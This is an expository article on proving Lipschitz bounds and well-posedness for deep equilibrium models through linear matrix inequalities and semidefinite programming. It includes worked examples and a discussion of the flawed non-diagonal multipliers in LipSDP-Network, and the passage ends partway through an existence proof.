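# Certifying Lipschitz bounds of deep equilibrium models with semidefinite programming

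## What is a deep equilibrium model, and what does a Lipschitz bound say about it?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network whose hidden activations are the solution of an equation. An ordinary network passes its input x through a stack of layers, one after another. A DEQ has a single hidden vector z with n entries, the hidden units, and z has to satisfy

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b).

The output is y = W_o z + b_y. Training sets the matrices W, U and W_o and the bias vectors b and b_y. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately; common choices are tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because z appears on both sides of the equilibrium equation, it usually has no explicit formula, so a numerical solver has to find it for each input.

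A Lipschitz bound for such a model is a number γ such that moving any input by some distance moves the output by at most γ times that distance. Engineers want a proven γ because neural networks can be so sensitive that an attacker can change a classifier's answer with a small, well-chosen disturbance to its input. For DEQs, the proof can take the form of a matrix inequality in the weights, which is solved using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation.

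The name comes from *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019). They observed that in sequence models that apply the same transformation at every layer, the hidden values tend to settle at a fixed point as the depth grows. They therefore solved for the fixed point directly with a root-finding method, which gives the same result as an infinitely deep network that reuses one layer's weights. Differentiating the equation at its solution gives the training gradient, so the solver's intermediate steps don't have to be stored. This cut memory use by up to 88% in their language-modelling experiments. (Training a network through its fixed point was an older idea, known from recurrent networks as recurrent backpropagation.) El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2020) studied the equation in the form above at about the same time, in *Implicit Deep Learning*.

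The transformation in Bai and colleagues' models can be as complex as a transformer layer, and *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) still uses "deep equilibrium model" in that broad sense. The matrix inequalities apply to a narrower form, with one affine map and one activation. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) also uses this form.

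### Ordinary networks are a special case

Take a network with two hidden layers, z₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁) and z₂ = φ(W₂z₁ + b₂), and output y = W₃z₂ + b₃. Stack the two layers into one vector z = (z₁, z₂). With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, the network becomes a DEQ with

W = [0 0; W₂ 0], U = [W₁; 0], W_o = [0 W₃].

All the nonzero blocks of W lie below the diagonal, so W is strictly block lower triangular. More layers give a larger matrix of the same shape, with each layer's weights one step below the diagonal. The first row of the equation has no unknowns on its right-hand side, so it gives z₁, and substituting z₁ into the second row gives z₂. This is the usual forward pass. (El Ghaoui and colleagues list the last layer first, which makes their matrix upper triangular.) Residual and recurrent networks can be written in the same form. A general W also allows cycles, in which a unit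 can influence itself, directly or through other units.

### The equation may have no solution, or two

Cycles can leave a model with no equilibrium or more than one, even with a single hidden unit. An example is the equation z = max(0, 2z + x), where any solution must have z ≥ 0. If x is positive, then 2z + x is also positive, so the equation becomes z = 2z + x. This gives z = −x, which is negative, so there is no solution. If x is negative, z = 0 is a solution because max(0, x) = 0, and z = −x is another because 2(−x) + x = −x, which is positive. The equation has exactly one solution only when x = 0.

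If a solver iterates the equation from 0 with x = 1, the values go 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing without limit. With x = −1, the iteration reaches the solution 0 within a few steps when it starts at 0.9, but diverges to infinity when it starts at 1.1. It stays at the other solution, 1, only if it starts exactly there. The output then depends on the starting point as well as on x, so the rate at which it changes with the input is not well defined.

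A DEQ is well-posed if its equation has exactly one solution z for every input x and every bias b. Feed-forward networks are always well-posed. The one-unit equation z = max(0, wz + x) is well-posed exactly when w < 1, so even strongly negative feedback such as w = −50 is allowed. Well-posedness is harder to determine with many units, but checking a matrix inequality in W is enough in many cases.

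### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

For a well-posed model, y is a function of x. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖y(x) − y(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

with Euclidean length on both sides. That is the definition in Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Any γ at or above L is a Lipschitz bound.

For a classifier, such a bound translates into a distance within which the answer cannot change. Suppose the entries of y are logits, one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Let class i win with margin m, meaning that y_i exceeds every other score by at least m. Now change the input by Δx, and let Δy be the resulting change in the output. The lead of class i over a rival j changes by Δy_i − Δy_j. This is the inner product of Δy with a vector that has 1 in place i, −1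 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|Δy_i − Δy_j| ≤ √2 ‖Δy‖ ≤ √2 γ ‖Δx‖.

If ‖Δx‖ < m/(√2 γ), the lead shrinks by less than m, so the model still predicts class i. The number m/(√2 γ) is the certified radius. With m = 1 and γ = 0.8, it is about 0.88. For example, take a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Shifting each of the 784 pixels up or down by 0.03 changes the image by a distance of 0.03 × √784 = 0.84. This is less than 0.88, so no such shift can change the prediction.

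A small γ does not by itself give a large radius, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to γ. Halving W_o and b_y halves both γ and every margin, so the radius stays the same. The bound also holds over the whole input space, including regions far from any real image, so the model may be much less sensitive to changes around a given image than γ suggests.

A Lipschitz bound γ on the logits also limits how much the predicted probabilities can change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, has Lipschitz constant ½ (earlier literature had given 1). The vector of probabilities therefore moves by at most γ/2 times the change in the input.

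### Why one settles for an upper bound

The certificate needs γ ≥ L. An estimate from below, such as the largest change that a simulated attack finds, proves nothing about the attacks nobody tried. The ideal would be L itself, and for ReLU one can write down what that involves. Near almost every input each unit is either active, with slope 1, or inactive, with slope 0. Collect these slopes in a diagonal matrix D. Differentiating the equation then gives the output's rate of change as the matrix

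W_o (I − DW)⁻¹ DU,

and L is the largest spectral norm of this matrix (the most it can stretch any vector) over all patterns D that some input produces. There can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. For 100 units that is about 10³⁰.

A cleverer method almost certainly can't avoid the enumeration in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem stays hard under strong restrictions. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) studied networks that add up their ReLU units, y = Σ max(0, u_r·x), where u_r is a row of U. Such a function is convex, which makes it easy to minimise. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of the rows, and deciding whether that length reaches a given threshold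 is NP-complete.

Even approximating L to within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extend this known result to a finer measure of difficulty in terms of the input dimension in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

A theorem from 2026 concerns a neighbouring class of functions. A parametric quadratic program asks for the vector v that minimises

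½ vᵀQv + xᵀHv + fᵀv subject to Gv ≤ g + Ex,

where x is a parameter and Q is positive definite, which means that vᵀQv > 0 for every nonzero v. There is then exactly one minimiser v(x) whenever the constraints can hold at all, and the map from x to v(x) is the solution map. Control engineers solve such programs many times a second, with x as the current state of a machine. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant L of this map is NP-hard and APX-hard. The second term means that approximation stays NP-hard below some fixed factor. Here, for every fixed c with 1 < c < √(17/16) ≈ 1.031, it is NP-hard to find a number L̂ with L̂ ≤ L ≤ cL̂.

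The hardness result also applies to DEQs. ReLU is itself a small quadratic program, since max(0, a) is the number r that minimises ½r² subject to r ≥ a. The hard cases in the proof have the solution map v(x) = M₁ max(0, M₂x), for certain matrices M₁ and M₂. This map is a DEQ with W = 0, U = M₂, W_o = M₁ and no biases. Allowing a nonzero W cannot make the general problem easier, because the general problem still includes these cases.

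The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the task of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each hidden unit stands for a vertex, and the active units form one of the groups. Li and colleagues choose M₂ so that the squared length of the sum of its active rows equals the number of edges cut, and M₁ close to a matrix of ones, so that L² is almost exactly n times the best cut. Johan Håstad had already proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the best cut to within a factor below 17/16. The factor for L is the square root of this because the cut corresponds to L².

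Conversely, some DEQs are solution maps of optimisation problems. If W is symmetric and I − W is positive definite, the ReLU equation z = max(0, Wz + Ux + b) is exactly the optimality condition for minimising ½ zᵀ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀz over z ≥ 0, so the DEQ maps x to the minimiser. If W is not symmetric, the equation is no longer the optimality condition for this problem, because the objective depends only on the symmetric part of W.

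Li and colleagues also found that approximation to within any factor below 22/21 stays NP-hard even when x is a single scalar parameter. Fixing either the number of variables or the number of constraints makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but for a network that means fixing its size.

So unless P = NP, any upper bound computable in polynomial time must exceed L by more than any given factor on some networks. The crudest bound for a feed-forward network is the product of its layers' spectral norms. Scaman and Virmaux worked out an idealised case with randomly oriented weights, in which this product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five linear layers. The analogous bound for a DEQ is ‖W_o‖‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖), and it exists only if ‖W‖ < 1. The two-unit chain W = [0 0; 4 0] fails that test because its norm is 4, even though it has a unique equilibrium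 for every input. Semidefinite programming does better because it can use more of what is known about the activation. Explaining how requires four pieces of matrix algebra.

### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive definite, written M ≻ 0, if vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. For example, [2 1; 1 2] is positive definite because vᵀMv = v₁² + v₂² + (v₁ + v₂)² for v = (v₁, v₂). The matrix [1 2; 2 1] is not positive definite, even though all its entries are positive, because v = (1, −1) gives vᵀMv = −2. A 2×2 matrix [p q; q r] is positive definite exactly when p > 0 and pr − q² > 0. M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v.

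A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires definiteness of a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on unknowns. Take the two-unit chain again and look for positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂, the diagonal of a matrix Λ, such that 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0. (An inequality of this form guarantees well-posedness.) Written out, it is

[2λ₁ −4λ₂; −4λ₂ 2λ₂] ≻ 0,

and the 2×2 test reduces it to λ₁ > 4λ₂. Equal weights fail, while λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 1 succeed. The solutions of an LMI always form a convex set, here a wedge in the plane, and that makes the search for one tractable.

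A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. One example is minimising ρ subject to [ρ 3; 3 1] ⪰ 0. The determinant ρ − 9 must not be negative, so the minimum is ρ = 9. Its square root, 3, is the Lipschitz constant of y = 3x. This is because the bound γ holds for a one-dimensional linear map y = ux exactly when γ² − u² ≥ 0, which is the same condition as [ρ u; u 1] ⪰ 0 with ρ = γ².

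The step between those two conditions is the Schur complement. For r > 0, completing the square gives

pv₁² + 2qv₁v₂ + rv₂² = r(v₂ + qv₁/r)² + (p − q²/r)v₁²,

so [p q; q r] ≻ 0 holds exactly when r > 0 and p − q²/r > 0. The same rule works for blocks: [M₁₁ M₁₂; M₁₂ᵀ M₂₂] ≻ 0 exactly when M₂₂ ≻ 0 and M₁₁ − M₁₂M₂₂⁻¹M₁₂ᵀ ≻ 0. Its use is to trade a quadratic expression for a larger matrix that is linear in the unknowns. The Lipschitz condition of Revay and colleagues contains the product ΛUUᵀΛ, quadratic in the unknown Λ, and the Schur complement turns it into an LMI.

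For feed-forward networks with activations such as ReLU, the resulting program is called LipSDP. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) gives a form in which the solver chooses ρ and a nonnegative diagonal matrix to minimise ρ, subject to one matrix inequality involving the weights. The Lipschitz bound is then γ = √ρ.

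## How does a matrix inequality prove a Lipschitz bound?

The proof runs the same network on two inputs and compares the results. Write v = Wz + Ux + b for the vector that enters the activation, so that z = φ(v), and write Δx, Δv, Δz and Δy for the differences between the two runs. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel:

Δv = WΔz + UΔx and Δy = W_oΔz.

These equations are linear and exact. The activation appears only in the step from Δv to Δz, which the proof replaces with a quadratic inequality. The problem then reduces to a matrix inequality that a computer can check.

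### From one unit to the whole layer

A slope-restricted activation satisfies

0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(a′))/(a − a′) ≤ 1 for all numbers a ≠ a′.

So if the input of unit i changes by Δv_i, its output changes by Δz_i = sΔv_i for some s between 0 and 1. The value of s depends on where the unit started and where it ended. To get rid of s, multiply two quantities that can never have opposite signs:

(Δv_i − Δz_i)Δz_i = s(1 − s)Δv_i² ≥ 0.

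For example, when the input of a ReLU unit goes from −1 to 3, its output goes from 0 to 3. Then Δv_i = 4 and Δz_i = 3, so the product (Δv_i − Δz_i)Δz_i is 1 × 3 = 3. The product is zero when the unit stays inactive (s = 0) or active (s = 1) throughout. For a single unit, the inequality is as strict as requiring 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, because s(1 − s) ≥ 0 holds only for s in that range.

This inequality is called an incremental quadratic constraint because it is quadratic in the differences between two runs. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* and wrote the constraint for slopes between any two numbers α and β as (Δz_i − αΔv_i)(βΔv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, satisfies this with α = 0.01 and β = 1. It also satisfies the weaker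 version with α = 0, which is used from here on.

A layer has n such inequalities, one per unit. Multiply the i-th by a positive number λ_i, add them all up, and collect the λ_i in the diagonal matrix Λ:

(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0.

This holds for every positive diagonal Λ, even if the units have different activation functions. The matrix Λ, called the multiplier, sets how much weight each unit has in the proof. It doesn't affect the network's behaviour, so the solver can choose whichever Λ gives the best bound.

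### The Lipschitz inequality and its proof

The goal is ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²‖Δx‖². Divided by γ and rearranged, this is γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δy‖² ≥ 0. It only has to hold for differences that the network can actually produce, but those are hard to describe. It is enough to find a Λ with

γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δy‖² ≥ 2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz

for all vectors Δz and Δx whatsoever, where Δv and Δy stand for WΔz + UΔx and W_oΔz. For differences that come from the network, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so the left-hand side is too. Control engineers know this trick as the S-procedure. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, describe it as replacing a conditional statement with an unconditional one by means of multipliers.

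The unconditional statement no longer contains φ. Both sides are quadratic in Δz and Δx, so moving everything to the left gives a condition on one symmetric matrix. In its strict form it is

[2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o, −ΛU; −UᵀΛ, γI] ≻ 0,

where commas separate the blocks in a row. Taking the Schur complement with respect to the block γI gives the Lipschitz inequality of Revay and colleagues:

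2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0.

They prove that if some positive diagonal matrix Λ satisfies this inequality, then a network with slope-restricted activations is well-posed and has Lipschitz bound γ.

1. The matrices W_oᵀW_o and ΛUUᵀΛ are positive semidefinite. Adding them back therefore leaves a positive definite matrix, so 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0. This is the well-posedness inequality, which guarantees exactly one solution z for every input (the next section shows why). So y really is a function of x.

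2. By the Schur complement, the block matrix above is positive definite.

3. Take any two inputs and the resulting Δx and Δz. Multiply the block matrix by the stacked vector (Δz, Δx) on both sides. The result is

 2ΔzᵀΛΔz − 2ΔzᵀΛWΔz − (1/γ)‖W_oΔz‖² − 2ΔzᵀΛUΔx + γ‖Δx‖² ≥ 0.

4. The terms with W and U combine into −2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz + UΔx), which equals −2ΔzᵀΛΔv. Also W_oΔz = Δy. Rearranging gives

 γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δy‖² ≥ 2ΔzᵀΛΔv − 2ΔzᵀΛΔz = 2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz.

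5. The activation constraint makes the right-hand side nonnegative. Hence ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²‖Δx‖², and taking square roots gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖.

(In the detailed proof by Revay and colleagues, the middle expression of line 4 has the wrong sign, but their end result is correct.)

The proof uses the activation only in line 5, apart from the appeal to well-posedness in line 1. The same certificate therefore covers ReLU, tanh and every other slope-restricted activation, and switching between them doesn't require solving anything again.

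The only network weights in 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ are W, the feedback weights among the hidden units. The Lipschitz inequality subtracts one term for the output weights W_o and one for the input weights U, both divided by γ, so a larger γ makes both terms smaller. If the well-posedness inequality holds for some Λ, the same Λ therefore satisfies the Lipschitz inequality for a large enough γ, whatever U and W_o are. This means that every network that passes the well-posedness test has a finite Lipschitz bound.

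### Finding the smallest γ

For a trained network the weights are known numbers. The unknowns are γ and the n diagonal entries of Λ. The block matrix is not yet linear in them, because it contains both γ and 1/γ. A change of scale fixes this. Multiply the Lipschitz inequality by γ and use Λ̂ = γΛ as the unknown:

2Λ̂ − Λ̂W − WᵀΛ̂ − W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ²)Λ̂UUᵀΛ̂ ≻ 0.

Now γ appears only as γ², which is ρ. The Schur complement then leads to the semidefinite program: minimise ρ subject to

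[2Λ̂ − Λ̂W − WᵀΛ̂ − W_oᵀW_o, −Λ̂U; −UᵀΛ̂, ρI] ⪰ 0.

The semidefinite program has n + 1 unknowns, where n is the number of hidden units, and the bound is γ = √ρ. The fully connected networks that Revay and colleagues trained on handwritten digits have 80 hidden units and 784 inputs, so the program has 81 unknowns and a matrix with 864 rows.

The program uses ⪰ where the theorem has ≻, because the smallest ρ lies on the boundary of the allowed region. Any slightly larger γ is a valid bound if the strict inequality holds at that γ. Lines 3 to 5 of the proof also work with ⪰, but the argument for a unique solution needs ≻, so a careful user checks 2Λ̂ − Λ̂W − WᵀΛ̂ ≻ 0 separately. Feed-forward networks always have a unique solution.

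A second way to remove the 1/γ is to take the Schur complement for the output term as well, which gives a matrix with three block rows that is linear in Λ and γ themselves. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, use an inequality of this kind for feed-forward networks. In training, the weights are unknown too, so products such as ΛW cause a new difficulty that requires separate methods.

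The two-unit chain from the previous section shows what the weights in Λ̂ are for. Let z₁ = φ(x), z₂ = φ(4z₁) and y = z₂. For ReLU the Lipschitz constant is 4. Here W = [0 0; 4 0], U = [1; 0] and W_o = [0 1], and the condition on Λ̂ = diag(λ₁, λ₂) and ρ becomes

[2λ₁ − λ₁²/ρ, −4λ₂; −4λ₂, 2λ₂ − 1] ⪰ 0.

The top left entry is largest when λ₁ = ρ, where it equals ρ. The determinant condition is then ρ(2λ₂ − 1) ≥ 16λ₂², and the smallest possible ρ is 16, at λ₂ = 1. This gives the bound γ = 4, which is exact. The first unit's weight, λ₁ = 16, is sixteen times the second's. With equal weights λ₁ = λ₂, the determinant would be negative for every ρ, and the method would find no bound.

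### One unit, worked by hand

With a single hidden unit everything is a number. Let w be the unit's feedback weight and suppose w < 1. For a multiplier λ > 0, the Lipschitz inequality is

2λ(1 − w) − W_o²/γ − λ²U²/γ > 0,

or, solved for γ,

γ > (W_o² + λ²U²)/(2λ(1 − w)).

The solver wants the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Since W_o² + λ²U² is never less than 2λ|W_oU|, with equality at λ = |W_o/U|, the smallest value is

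|W_oU|/(1 − w).

This bound is exactly the Lipschitz constant for ReLU. When the unit is active, z = wz + Ux + b, so z = (Ux + b)/(1 − w), and the output changes at the rate W_oU/(1 − w). The bound is also exact for tanh, because tanh has slope 1 at zero and some input makes its argument zero.

How much of this comes from the slope restriction? A cruder argument uses only that φ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning |Δz| ≤ |Δv|. Then

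|Δz| ≤ |wΔz + UΔx| ≤ |w||Δz| + |U||Δx|,

and if |w| < 1 this gives |Δy| ≤ |W_oU|/(1 − |w|) · |Δx|. The sign of w has disappeared. With U = W_o = 1 the two bounds compare like this:

| Feedback w | Slope between 0 and 1 | Only 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2/3 | 2 |
| −3 | 1/4 | no bound |

Assuming that the activation is nondecreasing improves the bound only when the feedback is negative. Suppose w = −0.5 and x rises. A nondecreasing activation makes z rise, so the feedback term wz falls and cancels part of the increase in x. Stronger negative feedback makes the network less sensitive. An argument that uses only |Δz| ≤ |Δv| has to allow for activations that reverse direction, such as φ(v) = −v. With that activation and w = −0.5, the equation is z = 0.5z − x, so z = −2x, and the crude bound of 2 is correct. With w = −3, the activation φ(v) = −v/3 is also 1-Lipschitz,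 but the equation becomes z = z − x/3, which has no solution unless x = 0. So no bound can hold for every 1-Lipschitz activation when w = −3.

The product of spectral norms for feed-forward networks has the same weakness. Pauli and colleagues note that it assumes only that the activation is 1-Lipschitz.

### Where the bound is loose

The one-unit bound is too large if the activation never reaches slope 1. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) has Lipschitz constant ¼, although earlier literature had given 1. For U = W_o = 1 and w = −0.5, this makes the plain bound of 2/3 three times too large. Dividing W, U and b by 4 and using φ(4v) as the activation gives the same network, but the activation's slopes now span the whole range from 0 to 1. The bound becomes |W_oU|/(4 − w) = 2/9, which is exact for the sigmoid.

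Biases are another source of slack. Neither b nor b_y appears in the matrix inequality, so the bound has to hold for all biases at once. Take

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This is y = x, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the semidefinite program returns γ = 2. The proof doesn't use the biases, so its bound has to hold for any biases, and for some of them 2 is the correct value. For example, max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x) equals 2x for x between −1 and 1, because both units are active there. With the original biases, the two units are never active together.

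Sometimes the bound is loose even compared with the worst choice of biases. Consider two inputs and

y = max(0, u₁·x) + max(0, u₂·x),

where u₁ and u₂ are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 120 degrees. Depending on which units are active, the gradient of y is 0, u₁, u₂ or u₁ + u₂. At this angle the sum also has length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and no bias can make it larger. To solve the program, note that swapping the units changes nothing essential, so Λ̂ = λI is an optimal choice. Checking the matrix along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) leaves two conditions:

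ρ ≥ λ²/(4(λ − 1)) and ρ ≥ 3λ/4, with λ > 1.

The best compromise is λ = 1.5, where both give ρ = 1.125. The certified bound is √1.125 ≈ 1.06, about 6% too high.

This slack comes from adding the constraints together. Enforced separately, the two constraints imply |Δy| ≤ ‖Δx‖, but the matrix inequality uses only their weighted sum, which is a weaker condition.

### LipSDP and the multipliers that had to go

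Before the method was applied to DEQs, Fazlyab and colleagues built LipSDP for feed-forward networks, starting from the fact that a nondecreasing activation is the derivative of a convex function. A network with one hidden layer, y = W_oφ(Ux + b) + b_y, has no feedback, so setting W = 0 in the semidefinite program above gives their program with all signs reversed. For several layers, they stack the hidden units into one vector, as in the previous section. Revay and colleagues kept the same argument but allowed any W, which meant they also had to prove that the equation has a solution.

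In later work on feed-forward networks, *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. Each layer then has its own smaller matrix inequality, linked to the next by a quadratic function of the difference between two runs of the network. These inequalities replace a single large one whose matrix is mostly zeros. The method also covers convolutional and pooling layers. A DEQ with cycles has no first or last hidden layer, so this split does not carry over directly.

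In one respect the original LipSDP went further than the version here, and it was wrong. Fazlyab and colleagues used multipliers T that are not diagonal. When all units share the same activation, they argued, one can also add a term for each pair of units i and j, with a weight λ_ij ≥ 0:

λ_ij [(Δv_i − Δz_i) − (Δv_j − Δz_j)](Δz_i − Δz_j) ≥ 0.

Adding a multiplier for each pair of units would raise the number of multipliers from n to n(n + 1)/2, which is 5,050 for 100 units. The extra multipliers can lower the computed bound but not raise it. The variant with all pairs is called LipSDP-Network. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer.

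The idea has a sound origin. In a single run of the network, (v_i, z_i) and (v_j, z_j) are two points on the graph of the same function φ. The slope between them lies in [0, 1], so

[(v_i − z_i) − (v_j − z_j)](z_i − z_j) ≥ 0.

Control theorists had used multipliers of this kind to study the stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities. But a Lipschitz bound compares two runs, so the inequality would have to hold for the differences Δv and Δz. For this, the proof in the LipSDP paper fixes a number c and studies the shifted activation φ(c + δ) − φ(c) as a function of δ. This function is slope-restricted and passes through zero. However, the function taking Δv_i to Δz_i is the shifted activation with c = v_i, and v_i usually differs between units. As Revay and colleagues explain, this means that the same function does not generally map Δv_i to Δz_i in every unit, even though the units all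 use the same activation.

The inequality can fail with just two ReLU units. Suppose the input of unit i goes from 0 to 1 and the input of unit j goes from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the output of unit i changes by 1 while the output of unit j stays at 0. The paired term is then λ_ij[(1 − 1) − (1 − 0)](1 − 0) = −λ_ij, which is negative.

The error can produce false certificates. Take the network

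y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. It has W = 0, U = [1; 1] and W_o = [1 −1]. Put the non-diagonal multiplier T = ½[1 −1; −1 1] in place of Λ̂. Then TU = 0 and 2T = W_oᵀW_o, so the block matrix in the semidefinite program has only zeros apart from the entry ρ. It is positive semidefinite for every ρ > 0, however small, and the program would "prove" that the network's output is constant. The diagonal choice Λ̂ = I gives ρ = 1, which is correct.

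Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) pointed out the mistake and gave a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. The theorem still holds when T is diagonal, by the proof above.

That restores the proof for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, whose multipliers are diagonal, but not for LipSDP-Network. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that bounds from the full set of multipliers almost coincide with ‖W_o⋯U‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they used as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because a faulty upper bound can fall below the true constant. The norm is also a lower bound only if some input gives every unit slope 1. For y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), it equals 2, twice the true constant.

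The faulty version still appears in some sources. The code page of Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues lists LipSDP-Network as the most accurate variant, and Luo and colleagues restate the coupled multipliers in their 2026 survey. Anyone who implements LipSDP from these descriptions should set all off-diagonal entries of T to zero.

A symmetric multiplier T can satisfy (Δv − Δz)ᵀTΔz ≥ 0 for all pairs of inputs to a layer of ReLU units only if T is diagonal. Suppose unit i is active and unit j is inactive for both inputs, and the other units don't change. Then Δz_i = Δv_i and Δz_j = 0, so the left side reduces to T_ijΔv_iΔv_j. Since Δv_i and Δv_j can have the same sign or opposite signs, this is always nonnegative only if T_ij = 0. Sorting activations need a different form of constraint because they mix the units within a group.

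## When does the equation have exactly one solution?

A DEQ with a slope-restricted activation is well-posed if some positive diagonal matrix Λ satisfies the well-posedness inequality

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0.

Revay and colleagues proved that the condition is sufficient. Their proof has a short part showing that there is at most one solution and a longer part showing that a solution exists.

Suppose z and z′ both solve the equation for the same x and b, and let Δz be their difference. The input terms cancel, so Δv = WΔz.

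1. The activation constraint gives (WΔz − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0, which is the same as Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz ≤ 0.

2. By the well-posedness inequality, the left-hand side is positive unless Δz = 0. So z = z′.

This doesn't rule out an equation with no solution. One example is a single unit with w = 1 and the softplus activation ln(1 + eᵛ), a smooth version of ReLU. The equation is z = ln(1 + eᶻ⁺ᵇ), and taking exponentials turns it into eᶻ(1 − eᵇ) = 1. It has one solution if b < 0 and none if b ≥ 0. The well-posedness inequality narrowly fails here, because 2λ(1 − w) is zero and must be positive.

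### The activation as a proximal map

The existence proof starts by reading the activation backwards. If z = tanh(v), then v = artanh(z), so

v − z = artanh(z) − z.

The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the slope of its inverse is at least 1, and the right-hand side never decreases as z grows. A nondecreasing function is the derivative of a convex function, here called f. For ReLU the inverse is not a function, because z = 0 can come from any v ≤ 0. The derivative f′(z) then has to be replaced by the subdifferential ∂f(z), the set of slopes of all lines that touch the graph of f at z and never rise above it. With this change, the same rule covers every slope-restricted activation:

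z = φ(v) exactly when v − z ∈ ∂f(z).

Equivalently, φ(v) is the number u that minimises ½(u − v)² + f(u). Mathematicians call this map from v to the minimiser the proximal map of f. Revay and colleagues proved that an activation is slope-restricted if and only if it is the proximal map of some convex f, and they list f for common activations:

| Activation | Possible values of v − z | f(z) |
|---|---|---|
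| ReLU | 0 if z > 0; any number ≤ 0 if z = 0 | 0 for z ≥ 0, infinite for z < 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0 if z ≥ 0; 99z if z < 0 | 0 for z ≥ 0, 99z²/2 for z < 0 |
| tanh | artanh(z) − z | ½[ln(1 − z²) + z ln((1 + z)/(1 − z)) − z²] |
| Sigmoid | ln(z/(1 − z)) − z | z ln z + (1 − z) ln(1 − z) − z²/2 |

Now put v = Wz + Ux + b into the rule. The DEQ's equation becomes

0 ∈ (I − W)z − Ux − b + ∂f(z),

where ∂f acts on each unit separately. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, introduced this form of the equation for DEQs. It is an inclusion, because ∂f(z) can be a set, and it separates the weights from the activation.

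### Why the inclusion has a solution

For one unit with w < 1, the line (1 − w)z − Ux − b rises with z and ∂f never falls, so their sum rises steadily and crosses zero exactly once. Monotone operators extend this idea to n dimensions.

Measure lengths with the weighted norm ‖u‖_Λ = √(uᵀΛu), which comes from the inner product uᵀΛu′. An operator F is monotone in this inner product if (F(z) − F(z′))ᵀΛ(z − z′) is never negative. It is strongly monotone if this product is at least m‖z − z′‖²_Λ for some m > 0. For the affine part of the inclusion, F(z) = (I − W)z − Ux − b, the product is

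ΔzᵀΛ(I − W)Δz = ½Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz.

So F is strongly monotone exactly when Λ satisfies the well-posedness inequality. The other part, ∂f, is monotone because each unit contributes a nonnegative product and the weights λ_i are positive. Λ must be diagonal for this step because a full matrix would also multiply one unit's change in ∂f by another unit's change in z, and that product could have either sign.

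General theorems on monotone operators now give exactly one solution, but there is also a direct proof that shows how to compute it. Let L be a number with ‖(I − W)u‖_Λ ≤ L‖u‖_Λ for all u. Choose a step size α > 0, and let p_α be the proximal map of αf, applied to each unit. Consider the iteration

z ← p_α(z − αF(z)).

1. If z is a fixed point, the rule for proximal maps gives −αF(z) ∈ α∂f(z). This is the inclusion again, so the fixed points are exactly the solutions.

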